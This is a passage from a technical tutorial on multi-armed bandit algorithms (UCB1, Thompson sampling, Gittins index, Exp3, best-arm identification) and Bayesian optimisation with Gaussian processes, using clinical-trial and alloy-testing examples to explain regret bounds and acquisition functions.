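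To find that number, the player would need to know the gap between the arms, which is what they are trying to learn. Without knowing the gap, they can guard against the worst case. After *N* pulls, an average is typically off by about 1/√*N*, so committing to the wrong arm could lose about *T*/√*N* in total reward, while exploring loses up to about *N*. The two losses balance when *N* is about *T*^(2/3), and the regret then also grows as *T*^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and the number of arms.

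*Epsilon-greedy* spreads exploration over all the rounds. In each round, the player pulls a random arm with probability ε and the arm with the highest average otherwise. This prevents the player from getting stuck on the worse arm permanently, but if ε is constant, the regret never stops growing. With ε = 0.1, at least 5 per cent of pulls go to B, so the regret grows by at least 0.005 per round.

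The player can instead reduce ε over time. If it shrinks as *t*^(−1/3), the regret grows at the same *T*^(2/3) rate as for explore-then-commit, and the player doesn't need to know *T* in advance. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proved that the regret grows only with the logarithm of time if ε shrinks as 1/*t* with the right constant. However, that constant depends on a lower bound for the gap between the best two arms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) notes that performance degrades quickly if this bound is not tight.

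According to Slivkins, a big flaw in both methods is that their exploration schedules ignore the rewards so far. If one of ten treatments has failed in all of its first fifty patients, epsilon-greedy still tries it at random as often as the second-best treatment.

### UCB1 and optimism

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer's paper also introduced UCB1, which directs exploration to arms that could still turn out to be the best. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". After one pull of each arm, the algorithm always pulls the arm with the highest score:

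UCB(*a*) = average reward of *a* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*ₐ)

Here *t* is the round and *n*ₐ is the number of times the player has pulled arm *a*. The formula is an acquisition function in which the average represents exploitation and the square root represents exploration. The square root, called the *confidence radius*, is large enough that the arm's true mean is very unlikely to exceed the score.

Suppose that in round 100 arm A has an average of 0.6 after 80 pulls and arm B an average of 0.5 after 20. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the scores are

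- A: 0.6 + √(9.2 / 80) ≈ 0.94
- B: 0.5 + √(9.2 / 20) ≈ 1.18

UCB1 therefore pulls B. The margin is wide enough to bring the score to 1.18, although an average of zeros and ones cannot exceed 1. If B's average stays at 0.5, the algorithm will pull it 29 more times before A has the higher score again.

Each pull of an arm narrows that arm's margin, while ln *t* slowly widens the margins of the others. UCB1 therefore always retries an arm that starts badly. For example, if A fails on its first pull and B succeeds on its first, UCB1 returns to A by round 7, even if B succeeds every time.

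Slivkins's proof that UCB1 works assumes that every arm's true mean is within one confidence radius of its average, which is true with high probability. The best arm's score is then at least μ\*, so any arm that UCB1 pulls must also score at least μ\*. A pulled arm's true mean is at most two of its radii below its score, so it is also at most two radii below μ\*. The arm's radius shrinks as it is pulled more often. Solving for the number of pulls shows that UCB1 pulls an arm with gap Δ at most about 8 ln *T* / Δ² times.

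This guarantee is weak for close arms and short horizons. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, it allows about 7,400 pulls of B, while choosing by coin toss would lead to only 5,000. After a million rounds, the guarantee allows about 11,000 pulls, while coin tosses would lead to 500,000. UCB1 usually does much better than its guarantee. If both observed averages stayed at their true values, it would pull B roughly 880 times in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 88.

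The margin must keep growing with ln *T* to avoid the greedy player's linear regret. Banihashem and colleagues prove that regret is also linear with a margin that doesn't widen with time, such as an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, because any fixed confidence level leaves a fixed probability of neglecting the better arm almost entirely. Higher confidence makes this probability exponentially smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

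### Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule from 1933, which matches each treatment's share of patients to the probability that it is the better one, is easy to implement. The player keeps a posterior for each arm's success rate and does the following in every round:

1. Draw one random success rate from each arm's posterior.
2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Update that arm's posterior with the reward.

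Suppose all success rates are equally likely at the start. The first arm has succeeded 6 times in 10 pulls, so its posterior is Beta(7, 5), with a mean of 0.58. The second has succeeded once in 2 pulls, so its posterior is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.50. The draw from the second posterior is higher 5 times in 13 (about 38 per cent), which is also the probability that the second arm is better. The algorithm doesn't need to calculate that probability, because comparing a single draw from each posterior produces the right odds.

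Thompson sampling explores less as the posteriors narrow. If the arms had paid out 60 and 50 times in 100 pulls each, the second would have the higher draw only about 8 per cent of the time. A greedy player would choose the first arm in both cases, and UCB1 would always choose the arm with the higher score, whereas Thompson sampling gives each arm a share of the pulls.

Thompson sampling attracted little attention in the twentieth century. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Agrawal and Goyal with the first proof, in 2012, that its regret is logarithmic. The method is now widely used, partly because it only needs a posterior that a computer can sample from. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, apply it to problems such as finding the shortest path through a network, where one trip also provides information about other routes that share its roads.

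### Why regret grows with the logarithm of time

Could a cleverer algorithm stop exploring altogether at some point? In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that it could not without risking linear regret. Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from an arm with success rate *p* rule out the rate *q*:

kl(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

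For arms that pay 0 or 1, the regret of any consistently good algorithm satisfies

lim inf R(*T*) / ln *T* ≥ Σ Δᵢ / kl(μᵢ, μ\*)

where the sum runs over all arms worse than the best, and Δᵢ is the gap between arm *i* and the best arm. "Consistently good" means that on every possible set of such arms, the algorithm's pulls of inferior arms grow more slowly than any power of *T*. Without this condition, the rule "always pull A" would be a counterexample, since it has no regret when A happens to be best.

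The logarithm comes from the risk of having been unlucky. Suppose the player gives up on B after *n* pulls with an average of 0.5. B's true success rate might still be slightly above 0.6, which would make B the better arm. The probability that such an arm would do this badly in *n* pulls is roughly e^(−*n* kl(0.5, 0.6)), and giving up on it would then cost an amount proportional to *T*. To stop this risk from growing with *T*, the probability must shrink like 1/*T*, which requires

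*n* ≈ ln *T* / kl(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 49 ln *T*

Each of these pulls adds 0.1 to the regret, so the regret is about 4.9 ln *T*. This is about 45 after 10,000 rounds, and it grows by about 11 with every tenfold increase in rounds. The bound applies in the long run, so an algorithm tuned to one problem can have a lower regret over a given number of rounds, as explore-then-commit did above with a regret of 36.

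UCB1's regret grows at this logarithmic rate but with a larger constant. KL-UCB, a refinement that computes its margins from the divergence, achieves the best possible constant when each arm's reward is either 0 or 1.

The formula is less useful when two arms are almost equal. If B paid with probability 0.599, the formula would give a regret of about 4,400 after 10,000 rounds, but even a player who always pulled B would lose only 10. Theorists therefore also study regret at the least favourable gap. For the best algorithms it is on the order of √(*KT*), and UCB1 comes within a factor of about √(ln *T*) of that. The hardest gaps are near √(*K*/*T*), which is large enough to matter over *T* rounds but too small to detect much earlier.

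### What works over a few thousand rounds

Few clinical trials or product launches last long enough for the growth rate alone to decide which algorithm is best. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, compared algorithms over horizons of this length. In one set of simulations they drew the success rates of two arms uniformly between 0.01 and 0.99, and averaged the regret over 100 such pairs with 5,000 runs each:

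| Algorithm | Regret after 1,200 rounds | Regret after 3,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.5 | 112 |
| Explore-then-commit | 25.2 | 46.9 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 23.4 | 56.1 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| KL-UCB | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Regularised greedy | 4.2 | 5.5 |

Choosing at random would have led to a regret of about 520 over 3,200 rounds, so even the greedy algorithm avoided most of that regret. Thompson sampling had an advantage here because its uniform prior matched the distribution the success rates were drawn from. But its regret was also less than half of UCB1's when Zhou and colleagues drew the rates from a different distribution.

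Their own algorithm, *regularised greedy*, always pulls the arm with the highest value of (successes + α) / (pulls + β). The constants α and β act like imaginary earlier results that make every arm look good at first. Suppose arms A and B each start with 20 imaginary successes in 20 trials. B's score falls to 0.6 after about 80 real pulls, which yield on average 8 fewer successes than the same number of pulls on A, and the player moves on to A. By Zhou and colleagues' approximation, the probability of locking in to B is below one in a thousand, compared with at least one in five for the plain greedy player.

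Regret still grows linearly in the very long run because the probability of lock-in is not zero. Over a few thousand rounds, though, accepting this small risk adds less regret than exploring forever. A version that does not need to know the horizon or the success rates had 10 per cent less regret on average than the best of thirteen standard algorithms. These tests used only two or five arms with fixed success rates, and the advantage was smaller with five.

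### The exact answer under discounting

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that neither Thompson sampling nor UCB comes from dynamic programming, the standard way to find an optimal plan by working backwards from every possible future. A player with a prior for each arm could in principle calculate an optimal plan this way, but the plan would need a choice for every possible record of successes and failures. Ten arms with rewards of 0 or 1 have more than 10²¹ possible records after 100 rounds.

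In 1979 John Gittins showed how to avoid this calculation if the player discounts the future, so that a reward *t* rounds from now is worth only γᵗ as much as one today, for some γ below 1. The player computes a number for each arm from that arm's posterior alone, now called the *Gittins index*, and pulls the arm with the highest index. No other strategy has a higher expected discounted reward. *The Gittins Index* (2025) explains it as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. The index is the guaranteed payment per round that the player would find exactly as attractive as the arm, if she could switch to the payment at any time. As a formula, it is

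G = max over τ of E[Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ] / E[Σ γᵗ]

where *r*ₜ is the reward from the arm's pull at time *t*, τ is a rule for when to stop pulling it, and both sums run over the pulls before stopping.

For example, an untried arm's success rate might be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. One rule is to stop if the first pull fails and otherwise continue for ever. The first pull has an expected reward of 0.5. After a success, the expected rate rises to 2/3, and all later rounds together have a discounted weight of 9. The ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time is therefore (0.5 + 0.5 × 9 × 2/3) / (1 + 0.5 × 9), or about 0.64. The best stopping rule raises this ratio to about 0.70, which is the arm's index. The player should therefore prefer the untried arm to a certain reward of 0.69 per round, even though the expected reward from its first pull is only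 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the index is about 0.87, because the player has more time to use what the first pulls reveal.

The result depends on four conditions: the player pulls one arm at a time, a pull provides no information about other arms, arms don't change while nobody pulls them, and the discount is the same for every round. A doctor with exactly 500 patients, who all count equally, doesn't meet the last condition, so the index is only an approximation in that case. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes work that uses optimism, as in UCB, to approximate the index efficiently.

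Even when the index strategy is optimal, the player may settle permanently on the worse arm. Discounting limits how much future rewards are worth today, so at some point testing the neglected arm again would give up more expected reward than it could gain. The best strategy for a player who discounts future rewards can therefore have cumulative regret that grows linearly.

### Patients who differ and arms that drift

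So far we have treated all patients as interchangeable. In a *contextual bandit*, the player sees some information before each choice, such as the patient's age and blood pressure, and has to learn a policy that maps this context to an arm. If the doctor runs a separate bandit for each group of patients, nothing learned about one group helps with another. With *G* groups of equal size, the worst-case regret grows from √(*KT*) to √(*GKT*).

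A model can use results from some patients to predict rewards for others. If the expected reward is a linear function of the patient's features, the algorithm can fit that function for each treatment and add a confidence radius that is wide when few similar patients have received the treatment. *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs* (Auer, 2002) used confidence bounds to reduce the growth of regret in such linear problems from *T*^(3/4) to *T*^(1/2). The algorithm can also use results from one arm to predict rewards for another. Nobody can test every possible dose of a drug, so the algorithm has to infer the effect of one dose from similar ones, as Bayesian optimisation does.

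Varied contexts can also make the greedy algorithm work well. If patients differ enough, a greedy doctor will give each treatment to some of them because different treatments look best for different people. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites proofs that greedy regret is then close to optimal for linear rewards. Banihashem and colleagues call the assumptions behind such results very strong, so relying on these results would be risky without checking that every treatment keeps getting patients. Contextual bandits are common in recommendation and advertising. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes language-model systems in which bandit algorithms select prompts and tools.

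An arm's rewards can also change over time, for example when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. UCB1 adapts slowly because its averages give old rewards as much weight as new ones. If an arm averaged 0.6 over 9,000 pulls and its success rate then fell to 0.3, it would take 4,500 more pulls for the average to reach 0.5. A common solution is to use only recent rewards, or to give older ones less weight. The player then has less data at any moment and must keep exploring. Auer showed that if the best arm changes *S* times, regret against a player who always knows the current best arm can be kept to the order of √(*ST*), ignoring the number of arms and logarithms.

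*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues) makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards, so an opponent may set them. Any rule without randomness then fails, because the opponent can predict the next pull. With two arms, the opponent can set the reward to 0 for the arm the player will pull and 1 for the other. The player earns nothing, although one of the arms must have had a reward of 1 in at least half of the rounds.

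The Exp3 algorithm avoids this by choosing at random, with higher probabilities for arms that have done well. It divides each loss by the probability of the pull that revealed it. A loss of 1 from an arm with a 10 per cent chance of being pulled therefore counts as 10, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when the player doesn't pull that arm. The regret is at most √(2*TK* ln *K*), nearly as good as the worst-case regret for ordinary bandits. However, this regret compares the player only with the best single arm over the whole period, which may be a poor standard if the best arm keeps changing.

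### When only the recommendation counts

A researcher who tests treatments in order to recommend one to all future patients faces a *best-arm identification* problem. Success depends only on the final recommendation, not on the outcomes of patients during the trial. It is measured by the recommendation's simple regret or by the probability of recommending the wrong arm.

This changes how the player should divide the pulls. In 1,000 rounds with arms A and B, UCB1 would pull A roughly 750 times and B 250 times. The worse arm would then have the higher average about 0.3% of the time. Pulling each arm 500 times would reduce this to about 0.07%, but would double the cumulative regret.

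The difference widens with time. An algorithm with logarithmic regret pulls B only about *c* ln *T* times, for some constant *c*. The probability that *n* pulls are misleading falls exponentially in *n*, so for this algorithm it falls only as a power of *T*. If both arms get a fixed share of the pulls, this probability falls exponentially in *T*. No algorithm can therefore be the best at both tasks.

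Pulling every arm equally often is wasteful when there are several arms and some are clearly bad. The number of pulls needed to tell two arms apart grows as one over the square of the gap between their average rewards. If three arms give a reward with probabilities 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, separating the top two takes roughly a hundred times as many pulls as ruling out the third. *Successive elimination* therefore pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops any arm whose upper confidence bound falls below another arm's lower bound.

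The player may have a fixed number of pulls and want the smallest chance of error, or a required level of confidence and want to stop as early as possible. In 2016, Garivier and Kaufmann worked out the smallest expected number of pulls that any algorithm could need to reach a required confidence. The ideal share of pulls for each arm depends on the unknown means, so their algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates the means from the rewards. It then calculates the shares that would be ideal if those estimates were right, and chooses its next pulls to bring the actual shares closer to these.

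## How does Bayesian optimisation choose the next evaluation?

The bandit algorithms above try every arm at least once. The metallurgist can't try every mixture, because five metals make infinitely many and each one takes a week to cast and test. She wants the input *x* that maximises an unknown function *f*(*x*), here the strength of mixture *x*. She has no formula for *f* or its derivatives, so she can't calculate which changes to the mixture would make it stronger. She can only pick an *x* and measure *f*(*x*), usually with some error.

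Guaranteeing success would take too many castings. Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*, cite a result for functions that change by at most *C* per unit of distance. On a *d*-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, guaranteeing a result within ε of the maximum takes (*C*/2ε)^*d* evaluations. With five metals, there are four proportions to choose, so if *C* = 1 and ε = 0.05, the metallurgist would need 10,000 castings, which would take about 190 years. Bayesian optimisation gives up this worst-case guarantee. It starts from a prior that makes some functions more plausible than others and looks for queries that are good on average under that prior.

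### How one result informs its neighbours

The usual surrogate model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions. For any single input it gives a normal distribution over the value of *f*, and for any finite set of inputs it gives a joint normal distribution. The *kernel* *k*(*x*, *x*′) sets how closely the values at two inputs go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

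*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖² / 2ℓ²)

It equals 1 when the two inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ sets how fast it falls.

Suppose the program has results *y* from *n* inputs, with noise of variance λ², and a prior mean of zero. The posterior is then another Gaussian process, with mean and variance

μ(*x*) = *k*ₙ(*x*)ᵀ (*K* + λ²*I*)⁻¹ *y*

σ²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − *k*ₙ(*x*)ᵀ (*K* + λ²*I*)⁻¹ *k*ₙ(*x*)

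Here *k*ₙ(*x*) lists the kernel values between *x* and each measured input, *K* is the matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the results, and the inverse matrix stops near-duplicate inputs from counting twice. The variance is its prior value minus a term that reflects how much we learn about *x* from the measured inputs.

With a single error-free result *y*₁ at *x*₁, the formulas simplify to μ(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*₁) *y*₁ and σ²(*x*) = 1 − *k*(*x*, *x*₁)². Say the metallurgist is varying the furnace temperature with a length scale of 50 degrees, and at 700 degrees she finds a strength two prior standard deviations above what she expected. The surrogate then predicts 1.77 at 725 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.47, and 1.21 at 750 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.80. At 850 degrees the prediction is 0.02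 and the standard deviation is almost 1, so she has learned practically nothing about that temperature.

The formula for the variance doesn't include the results *y*, so once the program has chosen where to measure, it can calculate how uncertain it will be afterwards without knowing the result. A program that always measured the most uncertain input could therefore plan every measurement before the first casting. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, note that such a plan collects at least 63 per cent of the information that the best possible set of queries would provide. But it is an inefficient way to find a maximum, because it measures unpromising regions as much as promising ones.

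### Expected improvement

Suppose the best value so far is 1.0, measured without error. The surrogate gives candidate A a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and candidate B a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Choosing the highest mean would select A. So would *probability of improvement*, the rule Kushner suggested in 1964, because A has a 50 per cent chance of beating 1.0 and B only 34 per cent. However, A is unlikely to beat 1.0 by much.

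*Expected improvement* takes the size of the gain into account. If *b* is the best value so far, the improvement from measuring *x* is *f*(*x*) − *b* when this is positive and zero otherwise. Under the surrogate, *f*(*x*) equals μ + σ*Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable, so there is an improvement whenever *Z* is above −*z*, with *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ. Averaging μ − *b* + σ*Z* over those outcomes, and counting the others as zero, gives

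EI(*x*) = (μ − *b*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is its density at *z*.

- For A, *z* = 0, so the expected improvement is 0.1 × 0.399 ≈ 0.04.
- For B, *z* = −0.4, so it is −0.2 × 0.345 + 0.5 × 0.368 ≈ 0.115.

The program therefore measures B, although B has the lower mean and will probably not beat 1.0. When B does beat 1.0, it wins by an average of 0.33, compared with 0.08 for A. If B's standard deviation were below about 0.28, the program would choose A.

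Kushner's rule can also pick B if it uses the probability of beating the best value by some margin. With a margin of 0.1, that probability is 27 per cent for B and 16 per cent for A. But the margin is hard to choose. Brochu and colleagues quote a warning from Jones (2001) that the rule is "extremely sensitive to the choice of the target". If the margin is too small, the program searches almost exhaustively around its best point before it looks elsewhere, and if it is too large, the program is slow to refine anything. Expected improvement is less sensitive to the margin. In Lizotte's experiments, which Brochu and colleagues also report, a margin of 0.01 worked well in almost all cases. Starting with a larger margin and shrinking it didn't help, which is surprising because it seems natural to explore first and exploit later.

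Expected improvement is the best possible score if the next query is the last one and the program must then recommend an input it has measured. When more queries remain, the score doesn't account for how a result could help choose later ones. Planning two queries ahead means considering every result the first might produce and finding the best second query for each, and every further step multiplies the work. Močkus and colleagues proposed expected improvement in 1978 as a substitute that takes less computation. When measurements are noisy, the highest result so far may just have been lucky, so Brochu and colleagues suggest calculating improvement over the highest posterior mean among the inputs already measured.

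### GP-UCB and why smooth functions are easier

GP-UCB carries the optimism of UCB1 over to Gaussian processes. In round *t* it queries the input with the highest value of

μ(*x*) + √β*ₜ* σ(*x*)

With a margin of two standard deviations, A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.8. B scores higher for any margin above half a standard deviation. UCB1 can't score an arm until the player has pulled it, but here the kernel provides a mean and a standard deviation even for mixtures that nobody has made.

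Srinivas and colleagues derived a formula for β*ₜ* that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In their simulation with 1,000 candidates, it sets the margin at 4.4 standard deviations in the first round and 6.2 in the hundredth. They got better results after dividing β*ₜ* by five, which makes the margin narrower than their proof requires.

If *f* is a random draw from the Gaussian process and the number of candidates is finite, the cumulative regret satisfies

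R(*T*) ≤ √(*C* *T* β_T γ_T)

for all *T* at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant *C* is 8 / ln(1 + λ⁻²), and δ is the failure probability used to set the margin. The remaining term, γ_T, is the *maximum information gain*, the most information about *f* that any *T* queries could provide:

γ_T = max over sets of *T* inputs of ½ ln det(*I* + λ⁻²*K*)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function stays within the margin at every candidate in every round. As in the proof for UCB1, the regret of a query is then at most twice its margin, or 2√β*ₜ* σ(*xₜ*). A query can therefore have a large regret only where the surrogate was very uncertain, and measuring there provides a lot of information. Since *T* queries can provide at most γ_T of information in total, the program can make only a limited number of high-regret queries.

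Smoothness matters because it makes the information from different queries overlap. Suppose the noise variance is a tenth of the prior variance. One measurement then provides 1.73 bits. A second measurement at another input adds only 0.53 bits if the function values at the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, but another 1.73 bits if they are uncorrelated. If the values at all inputs were uncorrelated, γ_T would grow in proportion to *T*, the regret bound would grow at least as fast, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. For a smooth function, the program soon has results close to every input, so further measurements add less and less information.

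The *Matérn* kernels make this precise with a parameter ν. Functions drawn from them are jagged when ν is small, and the kernel approaches the squared exponential as ν grows. For *d* inputs, and leaving out some logarithmic factors in the regret, the growth rates are:

| Kernel | Maximum information gain | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *d* ln *T* | *d* √*T* |
| Squared exponential | (ln *T*)^(*d*+1) | √(*T* (ln *T*)^(*d*+1)) |
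| Matérn | about *T*^(*d*/(2ν+*d*)) | about *T*^((ν+*d*)/(2ν+*d*)) |

The Matérn row uses a later, tighter estimate of the information gain than the original paper's. With ν = 5/2, the regret bound grows as *T*^0.58 for one input variable and *T*^0.83 for ten. The bound also applies to the metallurgist, who only cares about her final recommendation. The best input measured so far is at least as good as the average one, so its simple regret is at most R(*T*)/*T*, which shrinks to zero.

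A guarantee of this kind doesn't make GP-UCB the better rule in practice. When Srinivas and colleagues searched for the hottest of 46 temperature sensors in a building, GP-UCB and expected improvement performed about equally well, and both clearly beat the other rules they tried.

### When the program's choices depend on the noise

Engineers rarely believe that their function was drawn at random from a Gaussian process. Srinivas and colleagues also proved a bound for any fixed function that is smooth enough as measured by the kernel, but it grows as √*T* γ_T, which is worse by a factor of √γ_T. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and more than five inputs, this bound grows faster than *T* and is therefore uninformative.

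The extra factor arises because the program chooses its queries using its own noisy results. If a mixture scores high by chance, the program tends to measure near it next, so the errors in the data are no longer independent of where it measured. Confidence margins have to be wider to allow for this. Earlier methods with near-optimal guarantees avoided the problem by mostly ignoring the results when they chose queries.

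*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) gives a way to keep using the results. For each result, the program draws artificial noise with the same variance as the real noise, then adds it to one copy of the result and subtracts it from another. If the measured strength is 5.0 and the draw is 0.3, the copies are 5.3 and 4.7. Each copy has twice the noise variance of the original, but the errors in the two copies are independent, because the positive correlation from the real noise cancels the negative correlation from the artificial noise. The program uses the first set of copies to choose queries and the second to decide what to recommend. The choice of queries doesn't depend on the noise in the second set, so the narrower margins are valid there.

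This brings the simple regret down to the order of √(γ_T/*T*), ignoring logarithmic factors. A version that also discards weak candidates in phases has a cumulative regret of about √(*T* γ_T). Both rates essentially match the best any algorithm could achieve. The proofs assume Gaussian noise with a known variance. Takeno and colleagues also ran simulations with 4,096 candidates. When prior knowledge pointed to a promising region, the thinned algorithms beat the ones that mostly ignore results, but so did ordinary GP-UCB. The evidence therefore supports thinning more for its better guarantee than for better search.

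### Drawing a function from the posterior

The program can also use Thompson sampling, which draws one complete function from the posterior and queries the input where that function is highest. If the choice were only between A and B, and their values were uncorrelated, it would pick B about 35 per cent of the time. Thompson sampling has a practical advantage over GP-UCB because it has no margin to tune. For continuous inputs, the program has to draw the function approximately.

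GP-UCB and posterior sampling don't account for how many queries remain. GP-UCB widens its margin by a fixed formula and posterior sampling relies on the spread of the posterior, so both keep exploring even when the search is about to end. That suits minimising cumulative regret, but it can look wasteful when only three castings are left.

Theorists already knew that the average regret of posterior sampling grows as √(*T* γ_T), about as fast as GP-UCB's, but they knew less about unlucky runs. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) constructs a case with two options that are both much better than expected under the prior. Because their correlation is 0.5, measuring the first raises the second's estimate by only half as much as its own. The program may then keep choosing the first for half of all rounds, although the second is better. The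 probability of this shrinks only as a power of *T*, which rules out the kind of high-confidence guarantee that GP-UCB has. But the power in the proof is 17, which gives a factor of 10⁻³⁴ after 100 rounds, so this is not a practical reason to avoid the method.

The rest of their results are favourable:

- The old guarantee for the worst 1 per cent of runs was 100 times the typical regret bound. They reduced this multiplier to about 10, ignoring logarithms.
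- The expected number of queries that miss the maximum by more than any fixed amount grows only as a power of ln *T*.
- With high probability, total regret grows as √*T*, apart from logarithms, for the squared exponential kernel and for Matérn kernels with ν above 2.

The √*T* rate is much better than the *T*^0.83 above, and is possible because most queries eventually fall in a small region around the maximum, where there is less left to learn than in the whole range. The same argument works for GP-UCB. The argument doesn't cover ν = 1/2 or 3/2, both widely used, and the constants it leaves out can depend heavily on the number of inputs.

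### Knowledge gradient and entropy search

A result can be useful even if the input measured is a poor one, because it changes the predictions for other inputs. The *knowledge gradient*, which Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed in 2009, scores a query by how much it should raise the highest posterior mean:

KG(*x*) = E_y[max μₙ₊₁] − max μₙ

To calculate the knowledge gradient, the program works out how each possible result *y* would update the surrogate and what the best prediction anywhere in the range would then be. Like expected improvement, the knowledge gradient is optimal if one query remains, but it lets the program recommend an input it has never measured. It also accounts for noise. If A and B are uncorrelated and measurements are exact, it equals the expected improvement for both. With measurement noise of standard deviation 0.5, it falls from 0.115 to 0.063 for B and from 0.04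 to 0.008 for A, whose prediction was already so precise that a noisy result barely shifts it.

*Entropy search* scores a query by its information gain about the location of the maximum, *x*\*:

ES(*x*) = H[*x*\* | D] − E_y H[*x*\* | *x*, *y*, D]

This is the formula behind BALD, with the maximum in place of the model's parameters. If the best temperature is equally likely to be any of eight, the entropy is three bits, and a query that ruled out four of them would provide one bit of information. Later versions measure information about the height of the maximum, or about its height and location together. These methods also look only one query ahead, but they score a query by how much it is expected to reveal about the maximum and give no credit for a good result.

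The knowledge gradient and entropy search are both hard to compute. The knowledge gradient requires a new search for the maximum each time the score is evaluated. Entropy search needs the distribution of results given the location or value of the maximum, for which only rough approximations exist. Takeno (2026), in *Towards Regret Guarantees for One-Step Lookahead Bayesian Optimization*, says that nobody knows how valid these approximations are, and that regret guarantees for entropy search are still an open problem. For the knowledge gradient, existing proofs cover either eventual convergence or the case where options provide no information about each other.

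Takeno analysed a simpler lookahead rule, which Nguyen and colleagues had proposed in 2017. The program draws many functions from the posterior and finds where each has its maximum. It then chooses the query that would leave the smallest average standard deviation at those points. Because the posterior variance doesn't depend on the results, the program can calculate this without simulating any. Takeno proved that simple regret goes to zero if the score also includes a small bonus for uncertain inputs and the number of drawn functions grows with time. For the squared exponential kernel, the rate is 1/√*T* times a power of ln *T*.

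The bonus is included because the proof needs it. In the experiments, versions with and without it performed almost identically, and both often beat entropy search. They matched the knowledge gradient when there was little noise, and matched it or did slightly worse when there was a lot. The results are averages over only 16 runs, so small differences between the rules are weak evidence that one is better.

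### When to stop

Most programs stop when the budget runs out. A metallurgist who could tell that her best alloy was within 1 per cent of the maximum would rather stop and save the remaining weeks. Some rules stop the search when the expected improvement becomes tiny, but that doesn't guarantee that the best result so far is close to the true maximum.

In *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, Wang, Wang and Wei (2026) use the regret bound to decide when to stop. GP-UCB's regret in a round is at most about 2√β*ₜ* σ(*xₜ*), which the program can calculate. It stops once this bound falls below a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, its latest choice is then within ε of the maximum. For the squared exponential and Matérn kernels they consider, the program always stops eventually.

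The wide margin delays stopping. At 6.2 standard deviations, a program with a tolerance of 0.1 couldn't stop until the standard deviation at its chosen input was below 0.008. Wang and colleagues therefore tightened the bound for use at a particular round. The usual proof applies one wide margin to all inputs. They use a narrower margin for the input the program has just chosen, since that margin has to be right for only one input. They also calculate in each round how best to divide the permitted risk of error. They report that this saved evaluations and found solutions as good as or better than those from competing rules. But the guarantee assumes that the function comes from the Gaussian process in the program, with the right kernel.

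### Wrong kernels and many inputs

Someone has to choose the kernel, and a poor choice can mislead the search. Suppose strength varies over about 50 degrees, but the surrogate has a length scale of 200. After one exact measurement at 700 degrees, its standard deviation for the strength at 800 degrees is 0.47, when it should be 0.99. The program may then skip a narrow peak that the data don't rule out. If the length scale is too short, the surrogate treats neighbouring mixtures as unrelated, so the program learns little from each casting.

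The standard remedy is to measure a few random inputs, then choose the length scale that makes those results most probable. A prior on the length scale prevents extreme values when there are few results. A separate length scale for each input variable lets the program identify variables that hardly matter. A long length scale removes a variable, because the function is then nearly flat in that direction. Brochu and colleagues write that a small value does this, but their formula implies the reverse. Refitting can make the recommended input unstable. Takeno refitted the kernel every five queries in some experiments and found that the input with the highest posterior mean was often unstable, so he recommended the input with the highest value of μ − 2σ instead. The regret bounds above assume a known, fixed kernel, so they don't cover a program that keeps re-estimating it.

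Having many inputs makes everything far apart. Two random points in a unit cube have an average squared distance of *d*/6. With a length scale of 0.3, the squared exponential kernel at that distance is about 0.4 for one input and about 10⁻⁸ for twenty. A result then says nothing about almost any other point, and the surrogate falls back on its prior nearly everywhere. There are several ways around this:

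- Kandasamy and colleagues (2015) model the function as a sum of parts that each depend on a few inputs. This fails if many inputs interact.
- TuRBO, which Eriksson and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches within a small box around the best point. It enlarges the box after a run of successes and shrinks it after a run of failures, giving up some global exploration.
- Hvarfner and colleagues (2024) make the prior length scale grow with √*d*. This cancels the growth in distance, and they found that ordinary Bayesian optimisation then works well on many high-dimensional problems.

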